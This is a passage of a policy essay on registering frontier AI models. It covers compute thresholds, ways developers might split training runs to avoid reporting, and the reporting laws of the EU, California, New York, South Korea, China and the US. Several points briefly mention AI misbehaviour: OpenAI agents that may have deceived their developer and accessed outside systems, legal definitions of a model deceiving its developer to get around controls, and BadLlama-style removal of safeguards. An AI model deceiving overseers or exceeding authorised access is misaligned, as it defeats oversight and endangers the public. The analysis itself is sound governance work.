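DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why the counting rules matter. A developer that counted all 1.6 trillion of its parameters would report 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far above both thresholds. The correct count is 3% below the lower threshold, well within the 10% error McKernon and colleagues would allow in a filing. The formula also leaves out some operations, such as those a model uses to relate distant parts of a long text, so the true figure may be above that threshold. The regulator would need a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to require filing whenever the estimate is within the margin of error of the threshold.

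Officials can also use the formula as a quick check on the filings. If a developer reported 400 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 10²⁵ FLOP, the first two figures would imply 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and someone would have to explain the difference. The check cannot detect a developer that has changed all three figures to match.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Rahman uses an estimate that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, becomes three times as efficient each year. McKernon and colleagues cite studies in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, making training 2.5 to 2.8 times as efficient each year.

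If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. The table shows the results for *g* = 3 and *g* = 6.

| Years from now | Compute needed, threefold improvement (FLOP) | Compute needed, sixfold improvement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
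| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A government might set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because it considers models trained with that much compute dangerous. Two years later, at the slower rate, a developer could reach the same ability with almost a tenth of the compute. At the faster rate, it would need less compute than DeepSeek-V3 did. Either way, the developer could train an equally dangerous model far below the threshold and would not have to register it.

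One proposed registration threshold already seems too high to cover a highly capable model. McKernon and colleagues gave example values that were meant to exclude every model released before 2024 and include the next generation. A developer would register a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP or 10¹⁴ tokens to train, or that had 10¹² active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls well below all three values, unless its later training took more than nine times as much compute as its pretraining. Yet DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that the model was only three to six months behind the best in the world. The company was assessing its own product, but even if the gap were a year, the model would be well beyond anything available when the values were chosen.

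According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a smaller successor performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro before fine-tuning, while activating substantially fewer parameters. Fewer active parameters mean less compute per token, so training the successor would also have taken less compute unless DeepSeek used proportionately more text.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time for frontier training compute at about six months, or a sixteenfold increase in two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models as ordinary developers reach sizes that only the leaders could once train.

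Because of these two trends, a government has to keep raising the threshold if it wants to register only the few most advanced models, and keep lowering it if it wants to register every model with a given dangerous ability. This choice is hard for licensing, because a low threshold would delay many harmless products. Registering a harmless model only adds some paperwork, but a government that misses a dangerous one may not know it exists, which is a good reason to err toward a low threshold for registration.

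Whichever aim a government chooses, it will have to revise the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, reports that one draft has member states reconsider its threshold at least once a year. It also cites the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months. Few legislatures could act that often, so the law would have to let an agency change the threshold.

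### Compute that comes after pretraining

The formula covers pretraining, but developers now do a lot of further training afterwards. For example, DeepSeek made separate versions of its V4 models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then improved each with reinforcement learning. The compute for reinforcement learning depends on the number and length of the model's attempts at each task, which the developer may not know in advance.

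McKernon and colleagues would count all of this towards the total. This matters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because later training equal to 3% of its pretraining compute would take it past 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold that counted only pretraining would exclude the model no matter how much reinforcement learning followed.

DeepSeek then combined the specialists into a single model through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of others. Distillation makes it unclear whose compute to count. A small model may get much of its ability from a large one that another developer trained, so its own training compute would greatly understate what it can do. Adding the larger model's compute would correct this, but it would also put thousands of minor models that learned from a famous one over the threshold. Officials could instead ask developers to name any models theirs learned to imitate,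 so that they knew which ones to examine.

A model can also become more capable by using more compute on each answer, for instance by reasoning longer or by making several attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute when it runs. The paper found no existing compute threshold that counts this additional compute.

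DeepSeek's results suggest that extra computation during use can partly replace pretraining compute. The smaller V4-Flash, with pretraining compute of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in reasoning when it was given more time to reason. It still did worse than V4-Pro on knowledge tests and the hardest multi-step tasks. Extra computation during use would therefore increase some dangers more than others.

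A register cannot easily add the computation used to run a model to the total, because users decide how much to use after the developer has filed. The register's rules could require developers to report test results at the model's highest setting. Officials would then at least know what a user with a large budget could do.

### Why use compute at all

Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold because developers can estimate it before training, officials can express it as a single number, and outsiders can check it to some extent, since it requires physical chips. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which are dangerous.

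Scholefield and colleagues explain why other features of a model are less suitable than compute for setting a threshold. The number of parameters is harder to monitor, there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and a model's design is hard to reduce to a number.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues report her argument that the link between compute and ability is a pattern observed in past models, not a scientific law, so compute is a limited proxy for risk. The DeepSeek models support her argument. If developers can get similar results with a tenth of the compute, the amount of compute reflects a company's efficiency as much as its model's potential danger.

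Describing compute as a filter answers only part of this criticism. Officials can learn from test results that a model above the threshold is harmless, but nobody checks a dangerous model that falls below it. Hooker's argument is therefore stronger against using compute to exempt models from registration than against using it to add them to a register.

Supporters of compute thresholds disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which give figures. Three of the four set a threshold for licensing or monitoring, ranging from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP, and all four set a threshold for prohibiting training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Supporters disagree partly about how much risk to accept and partly about what should happen at the threshold, since a figure that is sensible for registration might be a poor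 choice for a ban.

### Thresholds based on ability or on the company

The scientists at the first IDAIS meeting wanted a capability threshold. Such a threshold would be tied directly to the danger and would not need adjusting each time training became more efficient. It would also cover a small model that had learned a dangerous skill through distillation.

A capability threshold is hard to apply because it cannot alone trigger registration before training, and because test results are open to interpretation. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Developers also run most of the tests themselves, so a company that wanted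 to stay off the register could test less thoroughly.

McKernon and colleagues combined compute and capability thresholds. Besides their general limits, they proposed a much lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or self-improvement, and for models shown to make it easier to cause harm in one. This lower limit could cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the general limits do not, but only after somebody had shown that it made such harm easier. The Beijing statement's wording, "compute or capability", allows the same combination.

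A third approach is to register companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A company that qualified would have to report on all its relevant activities, including models it used only internally and models that gained their abilities through reinforcement learning. Officials would not have to reassess the company's status for each new model.

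A duty on the company would also need a threshold, such as annual research spending, and would miss a small company with an unusually efficient method. It would work well alongside a compute threshold. The company duty suits the largest developers, because officials already know who they are and mainly need to know what they are doing. A compute threshold is more useful for finding a developer that nobody had been watching.

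### Splitting a run, and checking the filings

Registration above a compute threshold depends on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the UK and the United States have no independent technical way to verify a reported compute figure or confirm that a developer has disclosed all its runs.

Companies that rent out computing power could provide a check. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, recommended that the US government track data centres able to train frontier models efficiently, and make them verify the identity of customers who use large amounts of compute. The Oxford signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres.

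A cloud provider does not know how many parameters a customer's model has, but it does know how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Officials can turn this into a second estimate of compute:

training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved

The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP over 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the example implies that the chips ran at roughly half their top speed.

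Llama 3.1 405B shows how informative such records could be. Rahman reports that Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s during one 54-day period. In that time, those chips would have done 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ at a third of full speed. From these figures alone, an official could tell that the run had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and look for a matching entry in the register.

The check is less effective if the developer divides the work between providers. For example, a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally between providers in two countries. Each provider would see 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below a threshold of 10²⁵, so neither would have reason to report it. A developer might do this to avoid registration, or because no single provider had enough chips available.

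In simple cases, governments can detect a developer splitting a run across compute providers by making providers report at a much lower threshold than the one at which developers register, then adding up the reports for each customer. If the providers are in different countries, governments would also have to share the reports. *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2024) describes an international system that Robert Trager, the initiative's director, proposed at the Seoul summit. Developers and compute providers would both report, so governments could notice when a developer had spread a run across providers or countries to avoid scrutiny.

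Trager acknowledged two obstacles. The first is that customers expect their providers to keep their work confidential, so he suggested that, where possible, providers report only data about usage and not its content. Providers already use similar methods to detect customers who mine cryptocurrency without permission. The second is that governments would want exceptions for national security. Those exceptions could be large, because military and intelligence agencies may be among the users whose work other countries most want to know about.

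A provider may be unable to tell from usage data whether a customer is training a model or running one for millions of users, so many mismatches between its reports and the register would be innocent, and officials would have to ask the customer. Several leading developers, including Google and Meta, own much of their computing power, so for them the provider and the developer are the same company. Satellite images and electricity use can show that a large data centre exists, but not which models the company trains there.

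A determined developer could go further than using two providers and spread training over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Rahman modelled this and concluded that a well-funded company could exceed every existing or proposed threshold this way, though at growing cost. The conclusion relies on extrapolation, since the largest published run using the main technique took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of 10²⁵. It also concerns developers willing to break the law for months or years. The leading companies would find that much harder to hide because they have customers, investors and thousands of employees.

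Most of the remedies Rahman proposes are outside the model register. They include a separate register of advanced chips, a duty to register clusters according to their memory as well as their speed, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections. Tracking chips is especially useful because a scattered training run wastes computing power and so needs more chips. Without these measures, a model register would still give an accurate picture of companies that intend to comply. Hadfield and colleagues considered that valuable because a developer that failed to register would stand out as deserving closer attention. However, officials would need some other way of learning about that developer.

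### Whether a register becomes a licence

Opponents of registration can reasonably suspect that it will lead to further regulation. Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" for areas where policymakers later want licensing. McKernon and colleagues denied that they were proposing it as a first step toward excessive regulation, but their list of what a register would make possible includes licensing, compulsory off switches and limits on who may use the most powerful models.

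A flaw in the design could also turn registration into licensing. Hadfield and colleagues would let the government remove a model from the register if its developer made an inadequate or deceptive filing, and would forbid anyone to use an unregistered model. Together, these powers would let officials take a model off the market. Registration would then work as a licence if they could also call a filing "inadequate" because they disliked the model.

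The law can keep registration from becoming licensing by limiting officials' powers over the register. A filing could take effect as soon as the government receives it, and officials could remove an entry only for specific false or missing facts, with a right of appeal to a court. A government that later wanted licensing would have to pass another law and defend it in public. McKernon and colleagues argued for keeping registration separate from licensing because nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to set the conditions for a licence. A register would help officials gain that knowledge.

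Pressure for approval before release exists with or without a register. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, calls for compulsory vetting of frontier models. It also describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government used an export control directive to effectively suspend worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Officials acted after another company told them of a way around the model's safeguards, and the memo says they had not previously been involved in evaluating its safety. The lack of a register therefore doesn't protect a developer from having its model suspended, and may even leave it worse off, because the officials who make the decision may know less about the model.

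### Open-source work

Registration creates particular problems for open-source developers, whose models anyone can change and pass on. Under the Oxford signatories' proposal, even a university group that adapted a large open-weight model to a local language would have to file, and might not have the information the form requires.

McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagree about whether open models should face stricter rules, but thought they probably should, because nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied it. Their register would have developers state which parts of a model they share, so that officials could take this into account later, but it would not itself impose stricter rules. Most open-source projects are much too small to reach the compute threshold, so they would not have to register. For larger projects, the original developer could register once,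 and people who use the model unchanged could rely on that entry.

Registration needs a separate rule for modified models. The EU's rule is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the change is significant. As a guide, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the whole pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so almost nobody who adapts Llama would have to file.

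A register could use a lower limit for modifications. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after pretraining, though it would ban training above that limit rather than require registration. By the same formula as before, somebody could train Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 billion more tokens before reaching the limit. A register with this limit would exempt most hobbyists and researchers but cover a company that substantially rebuilt the model.

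Neither limit would cover the modification that worries safety researchers most, which is the removal of a model's safeguards. McKernon and colleagues cite an experiment called BadLlama, in which researchers did this to one of Meta's earlier open-weight models with only a little extra training. A compute threshold low enough to cover such a change would also cover many harmless ones, so registration is a poor tool for controlling what people do with a model after its release. The government can still use registration to learn, before the developer publishes the parameters, that the model exists and will soon be impossible to recall.

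## Which laws now require publication, reporting or registration

Legislators have done most to require what companies had already agreed to do voluntarily in Seoul. California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union requires them to give officials much of the same information. Legislators have done less on registration. The EU requires developers to notify it of their largest models, New York registers companies but requires almost no information about their models, and China has a large filing system, but filing there does not depend on training compute.

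The table leaves out Illinois, whose law resembles California's.

| Law | Who is covered | Threshold | What is published | What goes to government only | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Summary of training content; some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Notification, framework, model reports, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
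| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Framework, transparency reports | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Framework, transparency reports, list of registered companies | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | Registration open; in force from 1 January 2027 |
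| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies with very large AI systems | 10²⁶ FLOP and further criteria | No framework | Results of risk management | 30 million won | In force since January 2026, with fines on hold |
| China, generative AI measures | Public services able to influence opinion | None based on compute | Name and filing number of each service | Safety assessment, test questions, blocked keywords | Suspension of the service | In force since August 2023 |
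| US Executive Order 14110 | Companies training very large models | 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing | Training plans, security measures, test results | None in the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the register that the scientists at the IDAIS meetings wanted. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also decide that a model trained with less compute carries systemic risk, based on its abilities or number of users, so the Act combines compute and capability much as the Beijing statement proposed. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, without confidential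 details.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties also apply to developers who release their models under an open licence.

The EU AI Act also limits the freedom that the Seoul commitments gave companies to choose which risks their frameworks cover. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that the Commission says developers must address. They include cyberattack, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, loss of control, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A company that leaves cyberattack out of its voluntary framework, as Anthropic has, must still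 address it in Europe.

Most leading developers plan to show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company sends its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. By the time each model goes on the market, the company also sends a report covering the model's abilities, the risks assessed and the reasons for accepting those that remain. Companies must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish only summaries of the framework and reports, and only where this would help others assess or reduce the risks.

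The EU now requires companies to disclose information to officials, which is close to what the Oxford signatories requested in 2023. The public gets less information than the Seoul commitments promised. A company can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it must then show the AI Office in some other way that it meets the law.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so officials need a model's release date to tell whether its developer is late.

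Within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office used them to send developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model developers in the EU and saw the process from their side.

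The Office sent two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set asked about copyright and summaries of training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or joined informal talks with the Office.

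Press accounts have sometimes merged the safety and copyright requests. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. According to Mondaq, that figure refers to the copyright requests, so it is weak evidence that the EU has questioned 30 companies about severe risks.

A request for information must include its legal basis, a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It does not mean that the company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Seoul commitments give officials no such way to check what developers tell them. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

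On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act share most of their design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the New York act in December 2025 and the final version, which uses California's thresholds, in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Both laws place their main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500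 million in the previous year. Developers with less revenue must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines its thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of internal use. The company decides what to write about each one. The Act sets no level of risk at which development must stop, so the central promise of the Seoul commitments is still voluntary.

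Both states' laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The attorney general in either state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published rules or makes a misleading statement about whether it follows them. Before these laws, outsiders could only criticise a company for breaking its promises.

A developer can still change a commitment before it becomes inconvenient to keep. New York requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Under this rule, Anthropic could have withdrawn its general commitment to pause, since it published its reasons. xAI would have had to explain why it removed the specific thresholds in its draft framework if the draft had counted as its framework under the law. The penalties may therefore discourage developers from secretly departing from their frameworks more than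 from writing weak ones.

New York's Act also limits companies' use of rival models as an excuse for weaker safeguards. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It excludes information from a model if people could find much the same information from a source "other than a foundation model". A company therefore cannot treat a danger as outside the law merely because a rival's model gives the same help, but it can still argue in its framework that the extra danger is small enough to accept.

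#### Reports on models and incidents

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An ordinary system card containing this information is enough. The law firm Davis Polk says that New York allows companies to withhold only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. This is stricter than the Seoul exception, under which nobody can later ask to see what a company withheld.

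Internal use does not trigger a transparency report, because New York defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company. Large developers must instead send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California has a similar requirement. New York's summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 should reach the state by the end of April. Officials may share the summaries with other agencies, but the public cannot obtain them under New York's freedom of information law.

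These summaries are the first regular reports American law has required on models that only their developer can use. But a company doesn't have to attach the underlying tests, so its summary could be accurate even if the assessment was careless.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, compared with 15 days in California. If people are in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents.

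The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model and theft of its parameters count only if they cause death or injury, so the theft of a frontier model would not be reportable if nobody got hurt. Deception by a model counts even without injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk.

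Unless OpenAI's Hugging Face incident caused catastrophic harm or injured somebody, New York's duty to report it would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much they had raised the risk. OpenAI would make the first judgment on both questions. A simpler rule, such as requiring companies to report any unauthorised access to outside systems, would leave less room for argument.

#### New York's register

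New York goes further than California by requiring registration. Large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that companies must register by 1 January 2027.

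The statement has to contain:

- the company's name and any other names it uses;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its principal owners, which for a private company means anyone with at least 5%, now or in the past five years;
- three contacts, one of whom must answer questions from the government.

This is useful in an emergency, because officials will know whom to call. But the list includes no information about models, such as their names, training compute, test results or whether the company is already using them. The register that McKernon and colleagues designed would have included all of this except internal use before release. New York officials already have a good idea of who the state's large frontier developers are, and they will learn little from the register about what those companies are building.

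The office could add the name and compute of each frontier model to the register without a new law, because a company's statement must include "all the information required by the office". Unless it does, a company could train several new models without updating its statement until one of the reported facts changed or the two-year renewal was due.

To operate, a company only has to file a statement and pay a share of the office's costs. Unlike a licensing body, the office does not decide whether the company's models are safe enough. The penalty for failing to file, or to correct false information, is $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The attorney general can seek larger penalties for other violations, such as failing to publish a framework.

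The register is run by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

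A new research centre at Binghamton University will also help DIGIT by evaluating advanced systems and reviewing companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. Its work may let New York check what companies write, which matters more than how many documents the state collects.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of whether companies comply. An auditor with access to a company's records might see whether staff follow the published framework.

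### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but its safety duties apply only to systems that meet further criteria on their technology and risks. Companies with such systems must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties do not include publishing a framework.

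The law gives Korean officials a right to information, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would matter little to a company that can afford 10²⁶ FLOP of training. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### China's filing system

China has more experience with filing than any other country, but its requirement depends on a service's influence on the public, regardless of training compute. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, companies must assess the safety of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" and file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these services include public chatbots. Companies had completed 748 national filings by the end of 2025. Businesses that build a product on a model another company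 has already filed can use a simpler local registration.

A filing includes a safety assessment, test questions, a list of blocked keywords and the rules for labelling training data. The technical standard for the assessment covers 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The company also tests the model on questions it should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Regulators therefore learn much more about what a chatbot will say than about whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack or escape its operators' control.

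The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could train the country's largest model and use it only for internal research without filing, while a company with a small public chatbot would have to file. The IDAIS scientists instead wanted powerful models and training runs to be registered whether or not the public could use them.

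Observers disagree about whether this system is a register or a licence. Those who call it a register rely mainly on the written rules. The measures require an assessment and a filing, and cover administrative licences in a separate article. They also refer to earlier rules on algorithms, under which companies file within ten working days of starting a service. Hundreds of services have completed the process, so the government is evidently not reserving the market for a few companies.

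China's filing process is very close to a licence application, because a company must change its product until officials are satisfied. Local officials review the application and can test the model before sending the application to the national regulator. Companies generally wait for a filing number before they open a major service to everyone. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after receiving approval.

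China's filing system is in effect a licence for releasing a chatbot to the public. Developers can train large models and use them internally without filing them. The system is therefore a poor precedent for keeping registration a simple formality, but it gives little support to the fear that any register will control research.

### Federal law in the United States

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty that was closer to the IDAIS proposal than any current state law is. It came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, the day before the date on the Oxford statement. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planning to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, their protections for the model's parameters and the model's safety test results. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly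 on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can quickly end a reporting duty based on an executive order, but a legislature would have to repeal the laws in California and New York.

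The Trump administration has since preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The outside auditor could strengthen a safety framework, but the Accord is not legally enforceable and doesn't replace the former duty to report large training runs.

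The administration has also tried to discourage states from making their own rules. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House proposed a national framework. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides some state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

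They may still influence states. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broader AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. California and New York have kept their AI laws.

Congress has considered overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

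On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. For example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal deadline were longer. Legislators have not yet settled how to decide which of two rules is more protective when each is stronger in some respects.

Companies reasonably complain about having to comply with different rules in every state, but this complaint applies less to the frontier laws than to AI legislation in general. California and New York use the same thresholds and many of the same definitions. New York can also accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule if the company sends the state a copy. The costs of complying with both laws should therefore be modest for companies with revenue above $500 million.

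The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of any AI legislation as unclear. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

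### What the laws have produced so far

The laws have produced many documents but few visible consequences. China has recorded 748 filings. In the EU, developers have answered the first requests for information, but the Commission had announced no related fines by early December. South Korea is not yet imposing fines, and New York's law has not taken effect.

In California, developers have written frameworks to comply with SB 53. The state sued OpenAI in November, but the lawsuit has not yet led to a penalty. The public knows little about the incident reports that companies file confidentially. California must publish an anonymized summary of these reports each year from 2027, and New York must do the same from 2028.

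Governments have acted faster under other laws. In June 2026, US officials used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, and they did not need a register to find the company. A government that wants to stop a well-known developer can often find a legal way to do it. Publication, reporting and registration laws are more likely to help by giving officials earlier notice of a reason to intervene.

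Several of the IDAIS requests remain unmet. The Oxford signatories wanted registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives, as well as people who sell or use a powerful model. No frontier law requires this. In the EU, someone who adapts an existing model must do a very large amount of further training before taking on its developer's duties. New York counts further training towards a model's compute, but a person becomes a frontier developer only if they use, or intend to use, enough compute to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model with a little extra training would not have to register in the EU or New York.

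The Beijing signatories asked for a record of individual training runs, but current laws create only part of one. EU developers must notify the Commission once they know a run will pass the threshold. The United States has had no equivalent requirement since the executive order was revoked. The RAISE Act applies to companies as soon as they begin training a frontier model, but they can register without mentioning the run.

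The laws also do not require the most demanding disclosures in the Oxford statement. Developers do not have to predict how a model will perform in outside tests or convince a regulator, before release or during training, that it will stay within agreed red lines. Under the EU's Code, a company explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, but it can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

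The Venice signatories wanted states to adopt registration together and to restrict market access for countries that refused. The EU applies common rules across its 27 members, but no treaty requires the United States and China to register their models or tell each other about large training runs.

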